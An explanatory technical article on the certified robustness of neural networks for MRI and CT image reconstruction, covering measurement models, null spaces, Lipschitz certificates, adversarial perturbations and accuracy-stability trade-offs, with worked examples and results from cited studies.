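# Certified robustness of neural networks for medical image reconstruction

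## Background: computing an image from an incomplete scan

Medical image reconstruction computes a picture from a scanner's raw measurements. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals from the body, and a computed tomography (CT) scanner records how strongly the body weakens X-rays along many straight lines. Hospitals want shorter MRI examinations and lower X-ray doses, but both result in fewer or noisier measurements. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to compute good images from such data. A network has certified robustness if someone has proved that a small change in the measurements, whatever its cause, cannot change the image by more than a stated amount.

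### The measurement model

Most of the work starts from one equation:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and e is the error in them. The forward operator A maps an image to the measurements an error-free scanner would record. In the linear case A is a matrix. The equation is an idealisation. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) lists patient motion and uneven magnetic fields among the reasons the true A differs from the assumed one.

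In MRI, each measurement is one sample of the image's Fourier transform and gives the strength and phase of one spatial frequency. The full grid of samples is called k-space. An inverse Fourier transform of the full grid produces the image, but filling the grid is slow, and an examination can exceed 30 minutes. Accelerated MRI measures only some of the grid's lines, a quarter of them at four-fold acceleration. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) released a large public collection of raw scans with standard patterns for skipping lines. Its four-fold pattern always includes the central 8% of lines, which carry the coarse structure of the image. The other measured lines are chosen at random for knees and at equal spacing for brains. With a single receiver coil, the forward operator is A = MF, where F is the two-dimensional Fourier transform and M deletes the skipped samples.

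Most clinical scanners have several coils (15 for the fastMRI knee scans), and each coil responds most strongly to the tissue near it. Coil i therefore records yᵢ = MF(Sᵢx) + eᵢ, where the sensitivity map Sᵢ multiplies each pixel by the coil's response there. The extra coils provide extra equations, which in theory allow an acceleration as large as the number of coils. According to Zbontar and colleagues, the acceleration used in the clinic is usually two to three, because the coils' sensitivities overlap and the reconstruction amplifies noise.

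In CT, each measurement is a line integral, the sum of the tissue's X-ray attenuation along the path from the source to one detector pixel. Each row of A corresponds to one such line. As *TFPnP* (2020) explains, the dose can be lowered by using fewer viewing angles (sparse-view CT) or a weaker current in the X-ray tube. Using fewer angles reduces the number of measurements, while a weaker current makes each one noisier. Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) simulate the weaker current in *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset*, which contains over 40,000 chest slices. Each image has 362 × 362 pixels, or about 131,000 unknowns, and the simulated scanner takes 513 readings at each of 1,000 angles, or 513,000 measurements. There are more measurements than unknowns, but each measurement is based on an average of only 4,096 photons before the body absorbs any. *Computed Tomography Reconstruction Using Deep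 Image Prior and Learned Reconstruction Methods* (2020) describes a sparse-view test set with 128 × 128 pixels and 183 readings at each of 30 angles, which gives 5,490 measurements for 16,384 unknowns.

### What the data leave open

When A has fewer rows than columns, some non-zero image changes z satisfy Az = 0. These changes form the null space of A. Since A(x + z) = Ax, the scanner would record the same data with or without z. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the null space "invisible" to the imaging system. A single-coil image of 320 × 320 pixels has 102,400 unknowns, and four-fold acceleration leaves 25,600 samples, so the null space has 76,800 dimensions. Better hardware shrinks the null space only if the scanner takes more measurements.

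Reconstruction can also amplify noise, even when the equations outnumber the unknowns. The singular value decomposition of A splits the space of images into perpendicular directions, and A scales the component along each direction by a factor called the singular value. Directions with a singular value of zero belong to the null space. If the singular value is 0.01, the component reaches the data at a hundredth of its size, and the reconstruction must multiply it by 100 to restore it, which multiplies the noise in that component by 100 as well. Fifteen coils at four-fold acceleration give more equations than pixels, but many directions can still have small singular values.

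Bhadra and colleagues treat the two cases together by fixing a tolerance for noise amplification, say 100, and assigning every direction whose singular value is 0.01 or less to a "generalised null space". Simple linear inversion recovers the rest of the image stably. The part in the generalised null space can't be recovered from the data alone and has to come from prior knowledge of what images look like.

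The classical way to supply that knowledge is to choose the image that minimises

½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures disagreement with the data. R is the regulariser, a penalty on implausible images, and the number λ sets its weight. Total variation, a common choice of R, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so it favours images made of flat patches. Compressed sensing similarly assumes that the image is sparse (has few non-zero coefficients) in some representation such as wavelets. Both assumptions are crude; total variation, for example, tends to remove fine texture along with the noise.

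A network trained on thousands of scans carries a much richer prior, but a wrong guess in the null space still agrees with the data, so the data cannot reveal it. The image may then contain a hallucination, which is a realistic detail that the patient does not have, or lack a detail that the patient does have. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues argue in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) that missing data, and not only a badly built network, can cause such errors. They cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI reconstruction product, in which 94.5% of cases had good or fair image quality but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences showed newly introduced artefacts. The second figure counts all new artefacts, so the rate of invented anatomy may be much lower. However, some of them looked like signs of disease where other images from the same examinations showed no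 lesion.

### Direct networks, unrolled networks and learned priors

The simplest learned method computes a rough image with a fixed formula, then uses a network to clean it up. For MRI, the rough image usually comes from filling the unmeasured part of k-space with zeros and applying the inverse Fourier transform. For CT, it comes from filtered back-projection, the standard fast inversion formula. The usual network for the cleanup is the U-Net. Its first half applies small convolution filters and repeatedly halves the resolution, so that later layers cover larger regions of the image. Its second half repeatedly doubles the resolution, and at each level it also receives a copy of the features that the first half computed at that resolution, which preserves fine detail. During training, an optimiser adjusts the filters until the outputs match images from complete scans. Heckel and colleagues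 rate the U-Net as a very good compromise between image quality and the amount of computation required. However, its structure does not force the output to be consistent with the measurements.

Unrolled networks put A back into the computation. Their layers are the steps of an iterative reconstruction algorithm, stopped after a fixed number of rounds, with a network in place of some of the steps. A standard example is MoDL, which Aggarwal, Mani and Jacob (2017), in *MoDL*, derived from the objective ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − D(x)‖². D is a convolutional network that removes noise and artefacts, so the second term is small for images that D would leave alone. One iteration has a denoising step followed by a data-consistency step:

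zₙ = D(xₙ)

xₙ₊₁ = (AᴴA + λI)⁻¹(Aᴴy + λzₙ)

Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A, which carries measurements back to image space, and I is the identity matrix. The second line is the exact minimiser of ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − zₙ‖², a compromise between the data and the denoised image. For multi-coil MRI, the inverse has no simple formula, so MoDL computes it numerically with the conjugate gradient method. Every MoDL iteration uses the same D, and training adjusts D and λ together to make the final image accurate.

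For single-coil MRI, the data-consistency step acts on each k-space sample separately. Where the scanner took a sample, the step replaces the network's value z, computed from the denoised image, with (y + λz)/(1 + λ), where y is the measured value. If λ is 0.25, the measurement has weight 0.8 and the network's value has weight 0.2. Where the scanner took no sample, the step keeps the network's value. At four-fold acceleration, three quarters of k-space is unsampled, so despite its name, the step does not constrain most of the k-space values that an unrolled network produces.

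Unrolled networks are among the best performers in MRI, but they lose the mathematical guarantees of the algorithms they are based on once learned networks replace the original steps, as Kiss, Biguri and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Learned Algorithms for Computed Tomography Image Reconstruction Tasks*. Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* that unrolling is a way of choosing an architecture, and that the trained network does not in general minimise any objective of the form above. When Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, took a MoDL network trained with 8 iterations and ran it for 16, the image got markedly worse, whereas a convergent algorithm would have moved closer to its solution.

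The remaining family keeps a conventional iterative solver and learns only the prior. A network can play the part of the regulariser R, in which case the reconstruction really is the minimiser of a written-down objective and mathematicians can analyse it as such. Or a denoiser can take the place of the step in which the solver would apply R, an arrangement that goes by the name of plug-and-play. Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, uses the iteration

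xₜ₊₁ = D(xₜ − ηAᵀ(Axₜ − y))

The expression inside the outer brackets moves the image a small step, of size η, towards agreement with the data, and D then denoises the result. Unlike the training of MoDL's network, the training of this D does not involve the scanner. D learns to remove artificial noise added to clean images, so the same D can be used with any number of viewing angles or any dose. However, the iteration is not guaranteed to converge if D is unconstrained. The known convergence proofs require a condition on D, such as a limit on how much it can enlarge differences between its inputs.

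### Measuring image quality

Papers in this field report accuracy mostly by two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest pixel value in the true image with the mean squared error (MSE) of the reconstruction:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller error. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the peak brightness, and at 30 dB it is about 3%. An increase of 3 dB corresponds to halving the mean squared error.

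The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches, 7 × 7 pixels in the fastMRI benchmark, at the same place in the two images. For patches a and b it is

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + c₁)(2σₐᵦ + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μᵦ² + c₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + c₂))

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σₐᵦ the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1. The two scores can disagree about the same pictures. Zbontar and colleagues applied total variation to fat-suppressed knee scans at eight-fold acceleration, and when they raised the weight of the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, PSNR went up from 26.4 to 26.5 dB while SSIM fell from 0.417 to 0.357.

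Neither score measures whether a radiologist would find a tumour. Abo Oraig inserted artificial lesions into real CT slices under nine combinations of dose and viewing angles. The plug-and-play method's PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB below to 0.33 dB above that of total variation, yet lesions were easier to detect in its images in all nine settings, and the difference was significant in six. Plain filtered back-projection also beat total variation at this task. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher who tested one small denoiser and fixed no comparisons in advance. It is therefore weak evidence for any particular method, but better evidence that a half-decibel difference in PSNR can mean little for diagnosis.

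### Lipschitz constants and certificates

Accuracy scores describe the scans in a test set. Robustness concerns what happens to the image when the measurements change slightly, and the basic quantity for it is the Lipschitz constant. For a reconstruction map f, it is the smallest number L for which

‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ ≤ L‖y₁ − y₂‖

holds for every pair of measurement vectors y₁ and y₂, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The function f(y) = 3y has L = 3: move the input by 0.1 and the output moves by 0.3. Linear inversion that keeps singular values down to 0.01 can have L as large as 100. A small L is no sign of accuracy, since a program that returned the same picture for every patient would have L = 0.

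A certificate is a proven upper bound on the output change, or on the error, for every perturbation within a stated limit. For example, a proof that L is at most 5 implies that no perturbation of length 0.02 or less can move the image by more than 0.1. A certificate differs from a test, which covers only the perturbations it tries. In a typical test, an algorithm searches for the most damaging perturbation within the limit by repeatedly adjusting the perturbation in the direction that increases the reconstruction error and trimming it back to the permitted size. If the worst perturbation it finds moves the image by 0.03, the true worst case is between 0.03 and the certified bound of 0.1. A bound is vacuous if it is too high to exclude any outcome of interest, even if its proof is correct.

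Liang and colleagues also distinguish between two defences. Training a network on attacked examples gives it some empirical robustness, which can fail against other kinds of perturbation. Averaging a network's output over many noisy copies of the input can give stability within a definite radius around that input. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that "guarantee" has several meanings in this literature, and a proof that an iteration converges need not bound how far a perturbation can move its limit.

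Around 2020, neural networks were overtaking compressed-sensing methods in image quality, but most lacked the proofs of stability that compressed-sensing methods often have. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, preprint 2019, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020) reported that almost undetectable perturbations could cause severe artefacts in the output of MRI and CT networks. The sparsity-based methods tested for comparison stayed stable, so the fault could not lie in the scan data alone.

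## Stating the robustness requirement

A certificate proves one particular inequality, which whoever orders or builds the network has to choose first. The requirement "small changes in the measurements must not change the image much" does not specify where the change occurs, how large it may be, what to compare the image with, or which scans the bound must hold for. These details matter because a network can satisfy one version of the requirement and fail another badly.

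A single-coil MRI scan of 320 × 320 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1 and four-fold acceleration, can illustrate all of these choices. The Fourier transform is scaled to be unitary, so it preserves Euclidean length. The scanner records 25,600 complex samples, or 51,200 real numbers, and thermal noise adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. The squared length of the noise averages 51,200 × 0.01² = 5.12, so its norm is about 2.26. This norm varies little from scan to scan, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

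Adding a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels, each 0.1 brighter than the tissue around it, changes the image by a norm of √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5. The Fourier transform preserves this norm and skipping samples cannot increase it, so the lesion changes the measured data by a norm of at most 0.5, less than a quarter of the noise norm.

### Perturbed measurements or a perturbed image

Antun and colleagues searched for a small image change r that made a network fail, then gave the network the perturbed data y + Ar. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) object in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* that this misses perturbations that a scanner can produce, so they perturb the measurements directly.

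One of their reasons is that Ar is always the data of some image, but real errors may not be. In the single-coil example this makes no difference, because every set of 25,600 samples is the data of some image. But with 15 coils, the same scan gives 384,000 samples for 102,400 pixels, so most directions in the data correspond to no image, and thermal noise has components in all of them. An inaccurate forward operator causes the same problem, because if the real operator is A + E, the data contain an extra term Ex that may not be the data of any image.

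Raj and colleagues also give a two-pixel example of ill-conditioning. Suppose the singular values are 1 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, so the reconstruction multiplies the second measurement by 100. If the second pixel changes by 0.02, the reconstruction correctly changes by 0.02. But an error of 0.02 in the second measurement changes the reconstructed pixel by 2, and a search over image changes of norm 0.02 would never find that larger change.

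A robustness proof for a clean-up network such as the U-Net directly covers changes to the network's input, a preliminary image. Multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by that of the preliminary reconstruction gives a bound for changes to the measurements. For zero-filled MRI, the reconstruction's constant is 1 because a data perturbation and its zero-filled image have the same norm. The resulting bound may still be looser than necessary, because it covers preliminary images in all 102,400 dimensions, while data perturbations reach only 25,600 of them. In CT, the reconstruction's constant can be large because filtered back-projection amplifies fine detail.

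### Norm and budget

In image classification, researchers often limit how far each pixel may change so that a person cannot see the perturbation. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, point out that invisibility means little for frequency samples, and that it is more natural to measure perturbations against the noise model. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every sample, the Euclidean norm is a suitable measure because the probability density of a noise vector depends only on its length. A budget of 2.26 covers the noise in about half of all scans, and a budget of 2.30 covers it in practically all of them.

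A separate limit of 0.05 on every real and imaginary part covers the noise in about 97% of scans, but it also allows perturbations with a norm of 11.3, five times that of the noise.

In CT, the noise differs between rays. If 4,096 photons are sent towards a detector pixel and the body absorbs 99% of them, about 41 arrive. The reconstruction uses the logarithm of the count, which then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, against 0.016 for a ray that meets no tissue. A plain Euclidean budget weights errors in both rays equally. Dividing each error by the standard deviation for its ray before taking the norm corrects this.

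Many papers state the budget as a percentage of the norm of the data. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, allowed up to 2.5% for each coil separately, which prevents an attack from using a strong coil's budget on a weak one. They measured the background noise in their images and found it similar in scale. The running example's budget of 2.26 is comparable. If the root-mean-square brightness is 0.3, the image has a norm of 96, and 2.26 is about 2.4% of that.

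A limit on noise does not cover some physical changes, such as patient motion. Morshuis and colleagues also rotated the knee by up to 5 degrees before the simulated scan and rotated the reconstruction back afterwards. Such a small rotation changes nearly all the samples, and the norm of that change can far exceed the norm of the noise. In one U-Net reconstruction, a rotation of 4.9 degrees made a knee ligament look fuzzy enough to suggest a tear instead of a mild sprain. A requirement that covers motion needs a limit in degrees or millimetres, and a separate proof.

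### Random noise and the worst perturbation

Random noise with a norm of 2.26 does far less harm than the worst perturbation with that norm. The noise spreads over 51,200 independent directions, and its standard deviation along any one of them, such as the direction of the lesion's trace, is only 0.01. An adversarial perturbation can put the whole 2.26 into that direction, which is 226 times the noise's standard deviation. For the noise to reproduce a trace of norm 0.5, its component in that direction would have to be 50 standard deviations from the mean, which will effectively never happen.

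In Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, the gap is smaller but still large. They tested an unrolled network, among others, on simulated images of ellipses and on fastMRI knees, with Gaussian noise and with the worst perturbation they could find:

| Test images | Noise, % of data norm | Error without noise | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, worst perturbation found |
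|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | 8 | 1.45% | 2.50% | 18.98% |
| Knees | 2.5 | 7.08% | 7.22% | 9.20% |

Errors are relative to the norm of the true image. In both rows, the worst perturbation added at least 15 times as much error as random noise. Total variation had a similar gap on the ellipses (5.52% error with random noise and 20.72% with the worst perturbation), so the gap is not unique to neural networks.

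A worst-case requirement is reasonable because motion, uneven magnetic fields and an inaccurate A produce structured errors, for which nobody has a reliable probability distribution. Genzel and colleagues regard random perturbations as the more realistic model, since nobody normally tampers with scanner data. Morshuis and colleagues argue that perturbations like theirs could plausibly occur in practice because they were about as large as thermal noise. This is a weaker reason for a worst-case requirement, since equal size does not make a perturbation equally likely. The choice between random and worst-case perturbations also matters for training. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) shows that, for general linear forward operators, training with added random noise can give an estimator that is suboptimal against worst-case perturbations.

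### Output change or error against the truth

A stability certificate has the form

‖f(y + e) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lη  whenever ‖e‖ ≤ η

where η is the budget. The true image x does not appear in it. An error bound compares the output with x:

‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ ≤ Cη  whenever ‖e‖ ≤ η

Compressed sensing offers bounds of this second kind, with a small constant C, for images that are sparse enough. When η = 0, the inequality requires f to recover x exactly. No f can recover both of two images that differ by an element of the null space, so the bound can hold only for a restricted class of images. Using it in practice requires an argument that patients' images belong to that class.

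The triangle inequality connects the two:

‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ ≤ ‖f(Ax) − x‖ + Lη

A stability certificate bounds the last term. The term before it is the network's error on perfect data, which nobody can compute without knowing the patient's true image.

Insensitivity to the input makes a certificate easier to obtain, even when the reconstruction is wrong. A program that returns the same healthy knee for every patient has a Lipschitz constant of L = 0, so it meets any stability requirement under any perturbation budget, but it misses every lesion. Zero-filled reconstruction has L = 1 for all inputs, although its images contain smeared copies of the anatomy. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) uses the term "false negative features" for small features that are present in the sampled data but disappear in the reconstruction. A network with this fault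 may have a small Lipschitz constant and still lose these features without any perturbation.

Where true images are available, one can measure the error directly. Raj and colleagues, who also train against such perturbations, search for the δ within the budget that maximizes ‖f(Ax₀ + δ) − x₀‖² for each test image x₀, and average the results. This measures the error that matters to the patient, but the search does not certify that no larger error exists within the budget.

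### One scan or all scans, certainty or probability

A global certificate holds for every possible y, including data that no scanner would produce, and the developer computes it once. A local certificate covers perturbations around one recorded scan. It can be much tighter, but it requires a new computation for each patient. A local certificate is enough to answer one natural clinical question, whether a noise-free scan would have given nearly the same image, because the noise-free data Ax lie within η of the recorded y if the noise is within the budget.

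The centre of a local certificate should be something the hospital can compute. For this reason, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, centre their certificate on the output of the model in use. Earlier certificates of the same type bounded the distance to the output of the model before averaging over noise. Zhang and Frank's method applies to networks that output a single number, and they tested it on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, not on reconstruction.

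Many guarantees hold only with a stated probability, which may refer to the noise, the computation or the patients. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) bounds the output for most random draws of the noise, so the output can exceed the bound if the draw is unlucky or an adversary chooses the noise. Zhang and Frank's bound covers every perturbation within a radius, but the radius depends on averages that the user estimates from random samples, and there is a small chance that the estimates are wrong.

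*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos and Muthukumar, 2026) uses conformal quantile regression to compute an interval for the true value of each pixel. A network predicts the intervals, and its developer then adjusts their width on separate scans with known true images until they contain the true values at a chosen rate. That rate is an average over patients who resemble those in the separate scans, so it does not cover perturbations chosen to do damage. A requirement that gives a figure such as 95% is therefore incomplete unless it also states what varies, such as the patient or the perturbation.

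### A small lesion under a whole-image bound

Suppose someone has proved L = 1 for the network in the running example. For a perturbation of norm 0.5, the bound allows the image to change by up to 0.5, which is the norm of the lesion. The certificate therefore does not rule out a perturbation well inside the noise budget that hides a real lesion or creates a false one. For a perturbation that uses the full budget, the bound allows a change of 2.26, enough for 20 such lesions or a single one with a contrast of 0.45. The bound does not limit the change in any single pixel, because 2.26 exceeds the whole brightness range. The network may be much more robust than the proof guarantees.

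A change of norm 2.26 spread evenly over the image would alter each pixel by 0.007, which few readers would notice, yet it has the same Euclidean norm as the 20 lesions. Alaifari and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of one picture, one with Gaussian noise and the other with a feature that could be meaningful. Both changes have a norm equal to 10% of the picture's.

Image quality scores have the same weakness. Erasing the lesion from a reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB lowers the PSNR by about 0.01 dB. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for a whole brain. It assumes that erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³, about 5.8 mm across, makes the squared error there 100 times the average elsewhere, which changes the PSNR by about 0.03 dB. This calculation uses a simple error model and does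 not show how often networks erase strokes.

The obvious remedy is to bound the change within each small region. Morshuis and colleagues scored their reconstructions inside boxes marking known pathology, and Alaifari and colleagues aimed at small discs, but both were attacking reconstruction methods rather than proving anything about them. A task-based measure is more specific. One such measure multiplies the image by a template of the lesion, pixel by pixel, and adds the products to get a single number that responds strongly to the lesion and weakly to diffuse noise. A model observer is an algorithm that uses such numbers to decide whether a lesion is present. Mai and colleagues found no model observer in the 263 studies they reviewed, although their search terms omitted that field's vocabulary and could have missed some studies that used one.

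A limited search of the preprint literature found no published certificate for image reconstruction with a regional or task-based output measure. The closest work it found is *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which certifies classifiers that output many class labels and uses a separate input noise distribution for each output. The method works better when each output depends mainly on part of the input. In MRI, every k-space sample affects every pixel, so the method is not easy to adapt.

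A regional certificate would also need a smaller budget. One patient's data with and without the lesion differ by at most 0.5, which is within the budget of 2.26. A certificate that excluded lesion-sized changes in the reconstruction at that budget would force the network to show nearly the same region in both cases, so it could not display the lesion properly when it was present. The worst-case budget must therefore be smaller than the lesion's trace in the data. One workable requirement would set a worst-case bound for structured errors below that size and a separate probabilistic bound for thermal noise, which has a larger norm but almost never points in the lesion's direction.

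## What the measurements allow: accuracy against stability

For a given scan, no network can meet certain requirements for accuracy and stability. If two patients' images differ clearly but their data hardly differ, a reconstruction map that recovers both images correctly must change its output greatly when the data change slightly. These limits depend only on the forward operator, the noise and the images that patients can have, so a developer can estimate them before training a network.

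### A limit from two images

Take a reconstruction map f with Lipschitz constant L and two images x and x'. Suppose f reconstructs both from noise-free data with an error of at most η, where η now denotes the reconstruction error and no longer the noise budget. One can travel from x to x' in three steps: from x to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x', and from there to x'. The first and last steps have length at most η, and the middle one has length at most L‖A(x − x')‖. Therefore

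‖x − x'‖ ≤ 2η + L‖A(x − x')‖

and, after rearranging,

L ≥ (‖x − x'‖ − 2η) / ‖A(x − x')‖

In the two-pixel example of ill-conditioning, A = diag(1, 0.01). Let x = (0.5, 0) and x' = (0.5, 1). The images differ by a detail of norm 1, and the data differ by 0.01. If the error is at most 0.1 on both images, L must be at least (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80. If L is certified to be at most 5, then 1 ≤ 2η + 0.05, where η is the larger of the two errors, so the error is at least 0.475 on one of the images. A program that always set the second pixel to 0.5 would have an error of 0.5 on both, so a network with this certificate can do only slightly better on the worse of the two images.

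The 5 × 5 lesion in the running MRI example is a much easier case. With the fastMRI pattern for four-fold acceleration, the central 8% of k-space lines capture about 38% of the lesion's squared norm, and the randomly chosen lines capture another 11% on average. The lesion has a norm of 0.5 and changes the measured data by about 0.35 in norm, so exact recovery both with and without the lesion requires only L ≥ 1.4.

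Even if one pair of images is easy to tell apart from their data, other pairs may not be. But if a single L satisfies ‖x − x'‖ ≤ L‖A(x − x')‖ for every pair in a class of images, Kirszbraun's extension theorem guarantees a map with Lipschitz constant L that recovers every image in the class exactly from noise-free data. Compressed sensing relies on conditions of this kind, which ensure that sufficiently sparse images that differ substantially do not have nearly the same data. The existence of such a map does not imply that training will find it, or even that an algorithm can compute it.

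### The troublesome kernel

Mathematicians also call the null space the kernel. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, use the two-image argument to explain why trained networks are so often unstable. (*SIAM Review* published a revised version in 2025.) Their theorem assumes that a continuous map f reconstructs x and x' with errors below η, and that the data Ax and Ax' are also at most η apart. Then there is a ball around Ax such that, at every point ỹ in the ball,

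L_ε(f, ỹ) ≥ (‖x − x'‖ − 2η) / ε  for every ε ≥ η

Here L_ε(f, ỹ) is a local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which f enlarges a perturbation of norm at most ε added to ỹ. The theorem therefore shows that the instability occurs close to the data of a real image, and throughout a neighbourhood rather than at a single point.

Training is meant to make the error small on every training image, which is the first assumption. If it succeeds, two training images with nearly equal data are enough to make the network unstable. Such a pair also produces hallucinations. If x' is x with a tumour, adding A(x' − x) to the data of x gives the data of x', and the network reconstructs a tumour that the patient does not have. Subtracting the same perturbation from the data of x' makes the network miss a real tumour.

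Gottschling and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial tumour of norm 0.4 whose contribution to the data has a norm of only 0.0056. They trained a network to reconstruct one image with and without the tumour, then found small perturbations that made the tumour appear in one case and disappear in the other. A sparsity-based method did not recover the tumour at all. The table lists this tumour alongside the two earlier details.

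| Detail | Norm | Norm of trace | Smallest L for exact recovery | Smallest possible error if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pixel, A = diag(1, 0.01) | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.475 |
| Artificial tumour | 0.4 | 0.0056 | 72 | 0.19 |
| 5 × 5 lesion, four-fold MRI | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.4 | no limit from this pair |

The artificial tumour barely affects the measurements because the simulated scanner measured mainly low frequencies, and the tumour contains almost none. A uniformly brighter patch, such as the 5 × 5 lesion, always has some low-frequency content. The theorem's clinical importance therefore depends on how many medically relevant details are more like the tumour than the lesion.

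Forcing the image to agree with the data does not remove the instability, so the data-consistency step of an unrolled network is not evidence that the network is stable. A map with f(Ax) = x and f(Ax') = x' agrees perfectly with both sets of data, yet the pair cannot force any map to have a larger L.

*The troublesome kernel* also compares learned methods with sparse regularisation. For some problems, a network can achieve a lower error than sparse regularisation only by being unstable, and the larger its advantage, the more unstable it becomes. For a large class of Fourier problems, adding two images to the training set can turn a stable and optimal network into an unstable one, even if they are arbitrarily close to images already in the set. According to Iagaru and colleagues, the 2025 version proves that excessive accuracy on particular images causes hallucinations on others with high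 probability.

### The same conflict without a null space

A non-trivial null space is not necessary for the conflict. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, study problems with at least as many measurements as pixels and a full-rank A, so that noise-free data determine the image. They take η to be the largest error on noise-free data over all admissible images. Their stability constant C is the smallest number for which

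‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ ≤ η + C‖e‖

holds for every admissible x and every e with norm at most ε. They call f ε-stable if C is below 1, which means that noise adds less to the error than its own norm. Their trade-off theorem is

C ≥ (‖A†ẽ‖ − 2η) / ‖ẽ‖

where ẽ is a perturbation of norm at most ε that turns the data of one admissible image into the data of another, and the pseudo-inverse A† computes the corresponding change in the image. This is the two-image inequality with C in place of L, and C is never larger than L.

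If every array of pixels is admissible and the smallest singular value σ of A is below 1, then f is not ε-stable for any ε above 2ησ/(1 − σ). For the two-pixel scanner with η = 0.1, this limit is 0.002. For any larger ε, some perturbation of norm at most ε adds more than its own norm to the error.

Evangelista and colleagues blurred 256 × 256-pixel photographs and trained U-Nets to sharpen them, using 2,503 for training and 1,111 for testing. A U-Net trained without noise had a largest error of 8.3 on noise-free test data, or about 0.03 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With C at 36.7, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which has a norm of about 2.56 here, raised the largest error to about 102, or 0.4 per pixel. On one test photograph, the SSIM fell from 0.99 to 0.06.

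They then placed a stabiliser in front of the U-Net. It consists of three iterations of a conventional solver for Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the squared norm of the image. The stabilised U-Net had a larger error without noise (16.2), but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised it only to 16.6.

The next table converts their constants for five other methods into the largest errors over the test set. They tuned or trained these methods for noise with a standard deviation of 0.025.

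| Method | No noise | Noise 0.025 | Noise 0.06 | Noise 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on noisy data | 14.1 | 14.7 | 20.8 | 41.0 |
| Same, with stabiliser | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 |
| Tikhonov regularisation alone | 21.1 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| U-Net trained to imitate Tikhonov | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 28.9 |
| Same, with stabiliser | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 29.3 |

The U-Net trained on noisy data has the lowest error at the noise level it was trained for and the highest at five times that level. Adding noise during training raised the noise-free error from 8.3 to 14.1, a far smaller loss of accuracy than the instability of the first network might lead one to expect. The tests used photographs and random noise, so they provide little evidence about medical images, and the true constants for worst-case perturbations may be much larger.

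### Errors that no method can avoid

The inequalities so far allow a very accurate map if L is large, but noise limits the accuracy of any map, however unstable. Suppose the noise can be any vector of norm at most ε. Two images x and x' can then produce identical data whenever ‖A(x − x')‖ ≤ 2ε, because the midpoint between Ax and Ax' is within ε of both. A reconstruction map gives one output z for those data. Since ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x'‖ ≥ ‖x − x'‖, the error is at least ‖x − x'‖/2 for at least one of the two images.

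For given data y, the feasible set F_y contains every possible image that could have produced y with permitted noise. Its diameter is the largest distance between two of its members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all y:

K = sup ‖x − x'‖, over all pairs with Ax + e = Ax' + e' and permitted e and e'

No method can have a worst-case error below half of K. In the two-pixel example, with a noise budget of 0.005, both images can produce the data (0.5, 0.005), so every method has a worst-case error of at least 0.5.

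For some feasible sets, the worst-case error must exceed half the diameter. If F_y consists of three images at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, even the centre of the triangle is 0.58 from each corner. A method that always returns a member of F_y, however, never has an error above K. The smallest achievable worst-case error is therefore between K/2 and K.

A single unusual pair of images can determine K, while most developers report average errors. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding bound for the average. Informally, the average kernel size is the average distance between sample images that can share the same measurement, taken over the sampled measurements. Any method's average error on those samples is at least half the average kernel size. As before, the two errors for each pair add up to at least the distance between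 the images, and averaging over pairs preserves this. The best method's average error is at most the full average kernel size.

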